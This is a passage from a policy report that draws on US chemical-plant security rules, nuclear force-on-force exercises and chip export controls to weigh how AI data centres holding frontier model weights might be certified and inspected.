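One cause was that reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan, so they treated the 18 flexible standards as a checklist. Plants therefore had to design their own security without the freedom the standards were meant to give them. Under an interim process, reviewers were supposed to consider each plan as a whole, but it passed from one specialist to the next, and a single quality reviewer had to check thousands of plans.

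In July 2012 DHS switched to teams whose members read different parts of a plan at the same time. It approved 18 plans by the end of the year and expected to reach 30 to 40 a month. About 3,120 plans were still waiting for a review to begin, so GAO estimated in 2013 that clearing them would take another seven to nine years. By then DHS had devoted about $442 million to the programme, although that money also paid for sorting tens of thousands of plants.

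The backlog shrank much faster than that. By April 2015 it was down to 929 plans, and DHS was approving 80 to 100 a month, so GAO cut its estimate to between 9 and 12 months. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015), thought it likely that some plants would be due for re-inspection before DHS had finished with the first group. In 2016, DHS reported that it had eliminated the backlog.

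Officials gave several reasons for the improvement:

- Teams reviewed plans in parallel, and inspectors who knew the plants joined them.
- Reviewers and plants got better guidance, and the online forms became easier to use.
- DHS sent smaller inspection teams, which could help a plant correct its plan during the visit.
- Companies with several plants could reuse documents and procedures.

It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, because DHS had kept no data on how long the old process took. Some plants also left the queue without a review. The number of plants with a final tier fell from about 3,500 to 2,900 in just over two years. From 2007 to 2015, more than 3,000 plants got rid of enough chemicals, or changed their processes enough, to stop being high risk. This may be the programme's best result, since a plant doesn't need to guard chemicals it no longer has. An AI company can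 delete spare copies of its weights, but it has to keep the weights somewhere while it trains a frontier model.

A scheme for frontier training would cover perhaps a few dozen sites, so the time needed for each review matters more than the number of sites waiting. In 2013 DHS estimated that a review took about 6 months if the plan needed no changes and up to 20 months if it did. Twenty months is most of the two years that OpenAI's Abilene site had for construction. Officials would also get less practice from a few dozen sites than DHS reviewers got from thousands of plants.

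DHS could approve a plan that included defences the plant had yet to add, commonly within 6 to 12 months. Of the first 69 plants with completed compliance reports, 34 had missed at least one of these deadlines. DHS had no written procedure for such cases. It took no enforcement action and gave some plants more extra time than others. An AI certificate should therefore cover only defences that an assessor has seen working, and list any promised ones separately.

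### A fixed list for lower-risk plants

In December 2014, while the backlog was still long, Congress created an expedited route for plants in tiers 3 and 4. Congress intended the route mainly for smaller companies, which often lack the staff to write a security plan. DHS published the list of measures in May 2015 and opened the route in June.

| | Standard plan | Expedited plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could use it** | All four tiers | Tiers 3 and 4 |
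| **Requirements** | 18 performance standards, met in whatever way the plant chose | Specific measures, drawn from a list of 157 |
| **Check before approval** | Paper review and a visit | Paper review only |
| **If the plan fell short** | The plant could correct it and resubmit | The plant had to start again on another route |
| **Guarantee** | Inspectors confirmed that the plan fitted the site | The owner or operator certified compliance under penalty of perjury |

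An expedited plan was mostly a form with boxes to tick. By ticking one box, a plant confirmed that it would begin extra security measures within eight hours of a warning about a specific threat. A plant could replace a listed measure if it explained how the substitute met the same standard, and it had 12 months to add any missing measures. DHS staff checked that the plant had ticked every applicable box, explained any differences and signed the certification. They planned to inspect the plant about a year after approval.

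GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017) reports that only 2 of 2,496 eligible plants had used this route by April 2017. One then left the programme because DHS no longer rated it as high risk.

The most likely explanation is timing. DHS had already approved about 61% of the eligible plants before the fixed-list route opened, and most of the others had submitted a standard plan, so few had much reason to start again. The figure of 2 in 2,496 therefore understates the fixed list's appeal. The standard route was also getting faster, so a plant gained less by avoiding it.

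Strictness probably put off some of the rest. Officials from 6 of the 11 industry organisations GAO interviewed thought the prescriptive measures deterred plants, and 5 of the 11 called at least some of them too strict for the lower tiers. One measure required a plant to search every vehicle before letting it in. DHS officials explained that they couldn't judge from paperwork whether a plant's random searches would be good enough. The measures were strict partly because nobody would visit before approval. An AI scheme with fixed tiers and an assessor on site could be more flexible.

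Some plants wanted the visit because inspectors gave them useful advice. The threat of a perjury charge may have discouraged others, though neither of the two plants that signed the form was worried about it. These explanations come from DHS officials and a small, unrepresentative set of interviews. DHS never studied why so few plants took part, and didn't plan to.

The two users were small operations, each with one regulated chemical and little security expertise. They liked being told exactly what to do, and a contractor estimated that one of them had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees. Such savings would be negligible for a company building a frontier data centre. It would gain more from knowing the requirements before construction, a benefit unavailable to chemical plants that had already been built.

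The expedited route is therefore a poor test of pre-certified tiers for AI. It combined fixed requirements with self-certification, so its failure to attract plants doesn't show how operators would respond to fixed requirements that an outside assessor checks. Congress also barred plants in the two highest-risk tiers from using it, and a site that needs protection from state attackers would presumably belong in one of those tiers. DHS had to write one list for places as different as warehouses and university laboratories. Training sites have much more in common, so a fixed list should fit them better.

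If a government starts with individual reviews and publishes tiers years later, operators that already have approval will probably ignore the tiers.

### After the law lapsed

Congress gave the programme only temporary authority, which ran out on 28 July 2023. At the time, DHS rated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high risk. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for these plants, can no longer make them report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. Each owner now decides how much security to have.

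Many owners have probably kept their fences and alarms. A security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, told Quartz that a company of its size could and would continue with its existing plans, but worried that companies under financial pressure might not. Nobody seems to know how many have cut back. CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review. There isn't a good baseline either, because DHS had not measured how much the programme reduced plants' vulnerability. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) urged it to do so.

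The clearest loss is the vetting of staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. All the companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed said the end of this vetting was their most significant security challenge, because private companies have no access to the watchlist. AI companies that want to screen staff for links to foreign intelligence services have much the same problem, and the SL5 drafters doubt that private vetting is enough.

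GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. DHS had already rejected the idea in a letter of 24 August, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns. It pointed instead to ChemLock, a voluntary programme of advice and training. But CISA has cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments, and the number of CISA staff actively working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

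An AI scheme that rested on a temporary law could end the same way while its certified sites were still running. Published tiers would probably survive this better than individual approvals, because an insurer or customer could still hire someone to check a site against a published list. DHS's 157 measures are an example, since DHS noted in 2016 that any plant could use them as a reference, even one outside the programme. An individual approval is harder for outsiders to renew, because it depends on the judgement of officials who may have left.

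## Nuclear plants, a fixed adversary and mock attacks

The chemical rules never stated what size of attack a plant had to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, defines a single attacking force, called the design basis threat, that every power plant must be able to defeat. Each owner writes its own security plan, which the NRC approves. About every three years, a trained team attacks the plant with simulated weapons to test the plan.

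### What the public may know about the adversary

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes the attackers in some detail but doesn't give their number.

| Feature | What the public rule discloses |
|---|---|
| **Numbers** | One group, several groups or separate individuals, through one entry point or many; no figures |
| **Skills** | Military training, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment |
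| **Insiders** | Someone who passes on information, disables alarms or joins the violence; also an internal threat on its own |
| **Weapons** | Automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents |
| **Vehicles** | Land and water vehicles to carry the attackers, and vehicle bombs by land or water |
| **Cyber** | "A cyber attack", with no further detail |

The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other specifics secret. Publishing them would tell a terrorist group how many people it needs, but secrecy prevents people who live near a plant from judging whether the assumed force is realistic. RAND publishes the team size and budget for its attacker classes. That is probably safe for AI sites, because stealing weights depends more on technique than on headcount. A standards body could publish those figures and keep secret only the techniques that assessors try.

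Power plants have to prevent sabotage. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent theft, for which the rule gives a second, almost identical list. An AI standard could likewise name one attacker for theft of the weights and another for sabotage.

The threat has been in the regulations since 1979 and barely changed for a long time. In the 1990s it was a team of three attackers with one insider who gave them information but didn't fight, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC assumed a larger force. It imposed the new threat through orders in April 2003 and wrote similar requirements into its general rules in 2007. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revision added attackers willing to die and assaults by water, but not attacks from the air.

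An official threat definition can evidently stay out of date for decades until something terrible happens. When the NRC did act, its orders also applied to existing plants, so no plant could keep an approval based on three attackers. A body that certifies AI sites would want the same power over existing sites, and would need to use it much faster.

### Separate plans from one template

The threat is the same for every plant, but the security plans can differ. For example, a plant on a river has to defend against boats, while one inland may not. It is sensible for the regulator to set the threat and the owner to write the plan, because the regulator is better placed to judge what attackers can do and the owner knows its own buildings.

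In cybersecurity, the plans differ less than this suggests. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that 54 of the 55 operating plants based their cyber plans on the same industry template, and the other used the NRC's own guide. The template and the guide each contain 147 controls. Owners presumably chose the template because they knew the NRC would accept it. AI companies would probably do the same, and individual review would then become a check against a fixed list written by the industry.

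Inspectors also find the most problems in cybersecurity. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 41 cyber findings at power plants in 2025, compared with 20 from all other security inspections combined. Nearly all the cyber findings were minor, and the NRC expects fewer as the plants' programmes mature. It is nevertheless moving cyber inspections from every two years to every three, which its staff admit could delay the discovery of problems. That would be a poor example for AI sites to follow, since theft over a network is one of the main threats they face.

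In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its remaining fixed requirements with general goals. Under *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), each plant could work out how many armed responders it needs, instead of having to keep at least ten. A plant could be exempt from most of the physical security rule if it showed that no attack within the design basis threat could release more than a set dose of radiation, even if no guard or operator intervened.

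The outbound limit in an AI enclave relies on a similar idea. But the nuclear exemption is sound only if the harm threshold is. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, objects that deliberately causing a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would no longer count as radiological sabotage. (Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the industry's security for decades.) An AI regulator would likewise have to decide how much of a model a thief can copy before it counts as theft.

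### How a mock attack works

The test, called a force-on-force exercise, starts with a planning week. NRC inspectors tour the plant and use a model of the site to work through possible attacks. With advisers from US Special Operations Command, they choose a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. They then design an attack to destroy it.

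The attackers then rehearse, usually for two weeks. The plant prepares the simulations and can object to parts of the scenario that it thinks are unrealistic or go beyond the design basis threat. During the exercise week, the two sides fight with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that records hits. A second shift of guards, who take no part in the exercise, protects the plant.

The 2025 inspections covered 17 power plants and one fuel factory, with these results:

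| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | The defenders protected the target set | 30 |
| **Marginal** | The attackers destroyed part of the target set but not all of it | 1 |
| **Ineffective** | The attackers destroyed or disabled the whole target set | 2 |
| **Indeterminate** | Something artificial skewed the result too badly to tell | 0 |

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. Lyman estimates that 5–10% of plants fail each year. If inspectors visited 18 sites every year, as they did in 2025, the failure rate was about 6%, so his range looks roughly right, perhaps a little high.

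Plants did far worse before 2001. According to Lyman, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed, even though their owners had strengthened security for the tests. Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the attackers then, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says that owners often used guards from their own sites. If the NRC is right, the old results look even worse, because some plants may have lost to attackers drawn from their own guards.

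The NRC notes that, even after many earlier inspections, mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. In some exercises, inspectors saw that guards needed to move and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other. This is a strong argument for including mock attacks in any AI scheme, whether it uses tiers or individual review.

### Why a pass proves much less than a failure

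The NRC gives plants advance notice of mock attacks, for safety reasons and because the owner has to organise two sets of guards. Failing despite this notice is strong evidence of poor security, but a pass may show only that the plant was ready that week.

Two exercises are also a very small sample. If the attackers had a 20% chance of winning each exercise, the plant would still win both 64% of the time. Ruling out a chance that high with 95% confidence would take 14 straight wins, or 21 years at two exercises every three years. By then the plant would have different guards and probably different fences. Pooled results from all the plants are more informative, because every plant faces the same assumed attacker, but they describe the average plant rather than any particular one.

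The mock attackers aren't fully independent either. The nuclear industry's trade association manages one of the two teams that stage attacks on power plants, and two companies that own plants manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that they go easy on a plant.

Plants that fail have faced mild consequences. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "Green" finding, the least serious of the NRC's four grades. The plant must fix the problem, but the NRC takes no further action. An AI scheme should be stricter and suspend the certificate until the site passes a repeat test, because a buyer would otherwise keep relying on a claim that a test had disproved.

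The tests are getting weaker. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes plans to cap the difficulty of scenarios, using a scoring method that the industry is writing. The NRC would also stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through unattended openings. Its staff concede that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the full design basis threat. That seems fair, although other inspections will still review those routes on paper.

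In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners went further than their staff had recommended. Plants will help write the scenarios, and inspectors will treat the results as lessons instead of grades. At each inspection, the NRC will lead one exercise instead of two and watch another that the plant runs. After the cycle that ends in 2028, it will lead none and watch one run by the plant.

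Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that owners know their plants better than the NRC does, so their help will make the attacks more realistic, and that dropping the grades will let both sides concentrate on learning. Lyman considers the switch to plant-run exercises legally dubious because a 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations at least every three years. The industry proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and the former Navy SEAL who led the tests called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

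Groom has a point about local knowledge, but an owner can share what it knows without running its own graded test. Ungraded exercises may well be better for training guards, but they can't support a certificate, which needs a result. An AI scheme could require both frequent ungraded practice and an occasional graded test by outsiders.

### Mock attacks on an AI site

Some of these weaknesses would be easier to avoid at a data centre. A test carried out over a network puts nobody at risk of being shot, so only a few managers need to know about it beforehand. Tests that involve armed guards would still need advance notice.

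The test can also be closer to a real theft. Mock attackers at a nuclear plant have to pretend to blow up pumps, but testers at an AI site could actually try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. The assessor would then learn how fast the testers can take data, as well as whether they succeed. Suppose they get 20 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte file out in a fortnight without anyone noticing. At that rate, a complete theft would take nearly four years.

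Time is a bigger problem. A raid on a reactor is short enough to act out in full, but the strongest state operations (OC5) can spend years recruiting an employee or tampering with a supplier, which is longer than any assessor can wait. One partial solution is to extend the approach of RAND's SL3 test, in which testers start with inside knowledge and credentials. A test for a higher level could also give them an administrator's login, a server with altered firmware and several unpublished software flaws. The site would then have to stop an attacker who had already done years of work.

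This still doesn't reproduce an attack by a thousand experts whose methods are years ahead of anything public. Testers can't use a technique they have never heard of, and government testers who know of one may not want to reveal it to a company. If ten testers steal the dummy weights in a month, a leading state could surely steal the real ones. If they fail, it shows that those ten people couldn't do it with those advantages, which is useful evidence that the data centre meets SL3 but weak evidence that it meets SL5.

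### Enemies of the United States

Nuclear law doesn't require owners to stop the strongest attackers. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a rule from 1967, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from building in protection specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* contains the same exemption for newer types of licence.

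Read literally, "other person" could include terrorists, yet plants must prepare for attackers with military training who are willing to die. In practice, owners seem to be responsible for threats that a private guard force can reasonably handle, and the government for anything greater. Both can have a role against the same threat, such as an air attack. Owners don't have to be able to shoot down a plane, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes that a 2009 rule requires them to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats.

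The rule proposed in June 2026 would let some plants rely partly or entirely on the police or other outside forces for armed response, although relying on them entirely would need the NRC's prior approval.

An AI scheme that copied the 1967 rule would excuse companies from stopping state operations, which would make SL4 and SL5 pointless. It would also leave the weights badly exposed, because the government can't protect them from outside the building. A foreign army's attack on a reactor would be an act of war that the US military could see and respond to, but the military may never learn of a spy who copies weights through a bribed engineer, which leaves only the company's own controls to prevent the theft.

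For AI, dividing security work between the company and the government by task makes more sense than dividing it by attacker. The company can control its rooms, its software, its staff's access and the speed of its outbound link, even when the attacker is a state. Only the government can check staff against intelligence files, warn of a planned operation, or defend the site against missiles or an armed takeover. A private assessor can certify the company's share but can't inspect an intelligence agency or guarantee a military response.

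An SL5 certificate should therefore list the attacks left to the government and name the agency that has agreed to deal with each. If no agency has agreed to deal with an attack, the certificate should record that, because a customer may otherwise assume that somebody is guarding against it.

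## Chip exports, individual licences and pre-approved data centres

The US government already considers security when it decides which data centres abroad may receive the most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, makes these decisions. Its main aim is to keep the chips and their computing power from helping the armed forces of China and other adversaries. BIS normally licenses each export individually, and since 2024 it has also offered to approve some operators in advance. In 2025 it issued fixed security standards, though no operator ever had to meet them.

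### One deal, one licence

Suppose a Malaysian company wants several thousand NVIDIA chips for a new data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Such a sale has needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. Under *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter in the United States applies for the licence, names every party to the deal and explains what the chips are for. The exporter can't name a bank or freight company in place of the real recipient. BIS then makes a decision that applies only to that deal.

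Later applicants learn little from each licence decision, because BIS keeps applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves their release. A company can ask before applying whether BIS is likely to grant a licence, but the answer doesn't bind BIS.

The outcome also depends on general policy, which can change even if nothing at the site does. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. It then began judging these applications case by case, as long as the exporter certifies that it meets certain conditions and supplies supporting data (BIS, 2026). The presumption of refusal still applies to a Chinese company's data centres outside China, so the company may have a better chance of getting the chips for a data centre in China.

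### Approval before the chips ship

In October 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User programme, which already covered companies in China and India, to data centres. Once BIS approves an operator, exporters can ship chips to that operator's listed sites without a licence for each deal. Sites in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, are not eligible. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists what an application has to cover.

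| Area | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| **Physical security** | The defences at each location that will hold the chips, such as round-the-clock monitoring |
| **Cyber security** | A cyber security plan, logging and monitoring, the design of the network, and a plan for handling incidents; cloud companies also explain how they control customers' access |
| **Staff** | Who may enter the site or log in to its systems, and a personnel security plan |
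| **Supply chain** | A plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors |
| **Inspection** | A signed agreement to let US officials visit and check compliance |

Applicants must also list their current and potential customers, explain how much computing each use needs, and disclose any ties to armed forces or sanctioned organisations. These questions reflect the programme's main purpose, because a company that rents computing power to the wrong customer defeats the export rules even if nobody breaks into its data centre.

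A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the application. It also considers whether the host country's government has given assurances about safe and secure use. If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter with conditions tailored to the risk.

The 2024 rule sets no minimum standard for most of the areas in the table. The explanatory part of the notice mentions compliance with relevant NIST standards, but the legal text requires only a "cybersecurity plan". So the programme approves operators in advance but still assesses them individually. Operators can find out whether they qualify before they order any chips, but their architects have no complete set of requirements to design to.

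Approved operators must report to BIS twice a year on their chips, how they use them and who their customers are, and must promptly report any material change. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval, and it has already withdrawn some under the older part of the programme. In September 2025 it announced that it was removing the Chinese chip factories of Samsung and SK hynix from the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A company that plans a data centre around an advance approval therefore takes a political as well as a technical risk.

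BIS expected the 2024 rule to bring in ten applications. (The notice also gives the standard estimate for BIS paperwork, 29.4 minutes per submission, which is far too low for an application that includes a cyber security plan and a network design.)

BIS may well never have approved a data centre operator under its validated end user programme for data centres. Two lawyers, Crosby and López-Casero (2024), reported in *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* that BIS had publicly named none by 2 October 2024. The rule took effect that day, so this is very weak evidence by itself. But approved operators are supposed to appear on a public list, and there don't seem to be any later reports of one.

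### Fixed standards that never took effect

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It expanded the controls on chips and added controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. It also created two kinds of advance approval (compared on JD Supra). A company from the United States or a listed ally could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. A company from elsewhere could apply for "national" status, which covered a single country and required an arrangement between its government and the United States.

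This time BIS did set fixed requirements, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An approved operator would have to meet the FedRAMP High controls and nine others from NIST's catalogue, and an accredited outside firm would attest to this every year. One of the nine requires testers to try to get past the building's physical barriers, which the standards for government secure rooms (SCIFs) don't. The other requirements included:

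- no windows in the main server areas, and three provisions from the Defense Department's design manual for SCIFs
- guards on patrol day and night, or perimeter alarms with a response within 15 minutes
- no unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country
- extra vetting for people who had worked for companies from those countries
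- no reliance on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies
- a secure chain of custody for chips in transit, with any theft or tampering reported to BIS within 30 days
- dedicated machines for the weights of the most advanced models, shared with no other organisation

Private companies could do much of this staff screening themselves, because the US sanctions lists are public and applicants disclose their past employers. But a spy can invent a work history, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit someone after the company hires them. The rule also required a programme against insider threats, which might catch some of these people.

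The rule contained a figure for how fast weights may leave, which the SL5 draft still lacks. The operator had to set and monitor a maximum output rate for every interface that gives access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, that interface had to be narrow and carefully reviewed, such as a service that takes questions and returns answers. Extracting a 2-terabyte model in six months requires an output rate of about 1 megabit per second.

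The figure applied to each interface separately, so a site could have ten looser interfaces that would each take seven months to leak the model. A thief who used all ten at once would finish in three weeks.

The diffusion rule's requirements are hard to place on RAND's scale because they match different levels. Dedicated machines are part of RAND's SL3 benchmark, while the FedRAMP High controls first appear at SL4. The rule didn't name an attacker, so even full compliance wouldn't have shown whether a site could stop a criminal gang or a state. It did require each operator to analyse the likely threats to its sites, which brought back some individual judgement.

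In May 2025, just before most of the rule's obligations were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

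Only the complaint about burdens concerns the security standards. The rule also limited where companies could put their computing power. An American company with universal status had to keep at least half of it in the United States, and could place no more than 25% outside the listed allies and no more than 7% in any one country not on the list. These quotas had little to do with how well a data centre was guarded, but BIS abandoned the standards along with them. A security standard would probably last longer if it weren't part of a trade dispute.

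BIS abandoned the rule eight months before the January 2026 deadline for its main security requirements, so nobody learned whether operators could meet them, what they would cost, or how often assessors would refuse to attest. The detailed requirements were still in the federal code in late August 2026, although the government had promised not to enforce them.

### Who needs a licence in late 2026

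BIS at first promised to replace the diffusion rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to do so and would work on other rules. The result so far is a set of licence requirements with exceptions for particular companies and countries.

| Recipient of advanced AI chips | Position at the end of November 2026 |
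|---|---|
| Government agencies and listed companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | No licence |
| Other recipients in the UAE | Licence |
| Recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence, unless they belong to a US-headquartered company |
| Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Licence |
| Companies headquartered in China, wherever the site is | Licence |

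The third and fourth rows come from a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS added the five countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the rule brings much closer scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres abroad.

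The exemption for American companies depends on ownership rather than security. A poorly guarded American-owned site in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, although the exporter has to report the sale. A Malaysian-owned site has to apply for one even if it is well guarded. BIS has a reasonable motive, since it can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States, but any punishment would come only after a theft.

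The UAE has the most favourable terms. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) let the country's government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) counts two Emirati companies and eight large American technology companies among those approved. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) names the Emirati AI company G42 and the related firm Core42, and includes Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies. The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026).

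A company that isn't on the list can ask to join, and BIS has 30 days to decide (Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*). Accrediting a SCIF, by comparison, takes 12 to 18 months. Thirty days is too short for a serious inspection of a large data centre, so BIS probably relies mostly on documents and on what it already knows about the company. Companies not on the list still need licences, though Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has promised to look favourably on some applications.

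A place on the list shows that the US government trusts the company, but it doesn't give customers a security level for any of the company's buildings.

The public knows even less about the security terms in the wider agreements. In May 2025 President Trump announced deals to build frontier AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that cooperation with both countries come with security measures and safeguards, partly to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. The governments don't appear to have published detailed security requirements for the sites. The terms may be strict, but outsiders such as customers and neighbouring countries can't check them or compare them with the diffusion rule or RAND's levels.

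Export law also gives officials a lot of discretion over AI models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. This case concerned models, so it isn't a precedent for certifying data centres, but it shows how suddenly the government can act under these powers. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a data centre would want to know in advance how it could lose its approval and how it could appeal.

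### What a host country can do to a site

A data centre abroad is at risk from its host government as well as from foreign spies and criminals. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a planned series, sets out the risks but doesn't yet estimate how likely each one is. The project has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds such data centres.

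One legal risk is that the host government may be able to order an operator to disclose data or change how it runs the site. Even close allies have laws and intelligence interests that differ from those of the United States. Guards and locked doors don't help when the law requires the operator to let the government in. The diffusion rule required operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but a private company can hardly stop the host country's police or army.

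The 2024 programme dealt with this through assurances from the host government. An assurance has some value, because a government that breaks it could lose access to American chips. But an assessor can't test an assurance the way they can test an alarm, and a new government may not honour it.

American AI companies could gradually come to depend on data centres in one country. Large data centres are expensive and hard to move, so that country's government would gain leverage over the companies and over the United States. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but accepts that AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. Security controls inside a data centre do not reduce this leverage. A company could reduce it by keeping enough spare capacity elsewhere, though idle chips are very expensive.

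In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the structures, interrupted the power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

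A site could meet every requirement for protecting weights and still have no effective defence against such an attack. Operators can strengthen buildings, put them underground or jam drones, but Brookings doubts that these expensive measures would reliably stop a sustained attack by many cheap drones. Attackers could also target the power supply outside the fence.

American officials also have fewer ways to check a foreign site. An article in Lawfare about spying in shared data centres notes that US regulators have no jurisdiction overseas, and advises AI companies to find out who shares their building. The 2024 programme partly addressed this problem by making inspection a condition of approval. An operator that refused a visit would risk losing its approval and its easy supply of new chips. It would keep the chips it already had, so the threat of losing approval is strongest while a site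 is still growing.

Brookings argues for asking which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It notes that answering users' questions works better near the users, while training depends much less on location. The security case for keeping work at home is therefore stronger for training. The main arguments for training abroad are practical. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, and some states and counties are considering or have passed bans on new data centres, while Gulf countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment.

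Under the diffusion rule, approved operators needed special permission to train the most advanced models outside the United States and the listed allies. They could store such a model's weights elsewhere, but only at a site that met the main security requirements and was owned or operated by a company from the United States or a listed ally. The rule thus combined a fixed security standard for the site with separate conditions on its location and its owner or operator. This seems sensible, since even a very secure building gives its operator no control over the host government.

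An operator can at least prepare for seizure by encrypting the stored weights, keeping the keys in another country and erasing the working copies when a warning comes. The host would then get the chips but not the model. This works only if the warning comes in time, because the weights have to be readable while the machines use them.

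## Who would certify, inspect and enforce in the United States

No American agency has the job of certifying private AI data centres. Mitch and colleagues, whose RAND study covered the chemical plant programme, also asked who could run a security scheme for AI developers. They compared schemes that make American companies meet security standards, in industries from nuclear power to payment cards, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. (The text refers to seven schemes, but one table lists eight.)

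The interviews took place in early 2025, just as a new administration arrived, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part. Few interviewees worked for AI companies at the time. A bigger problem is that little public data exists on how secure companies are under each scheme. The team therefore couldn't say which schemes stop the most attacks, and the study is better evidence on what makes companies comply.

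### What went wrong in other industries

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a scheme needs security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, enforcement, and leaders with enough authority, staff and expertise. Where one of these four is weak, fewer companies comply.

The electricity industry's standards body, NERC, ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow its standards. In 2005, Congress gave it the power to penalise them. But legal power doesn't help much without staff. The federal office that protects medical records oversees more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, its investigative staff shrank by 30%, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose.

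Private and government bodies have both had trouble setting security requirements and keeping them up to date. NERC's cybersecurity standards left out some best practices that a leading standards organisation recommends, and the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

Self-certification has a poor record. The Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of contractors and found basic gaps, such as missing multifactor authentication, even though these companies could have lost government contracts. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

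Outside checks can fail too. Before certifying shops and payment companies, assessors scan their networks for known flaws. Researchers found that some scanning tools missed such flaws, so some businesses were certified despite serious weaknesses.

Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem, which works only if the company expects a harsher penalty for missing it.

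### A regulator created by Congress

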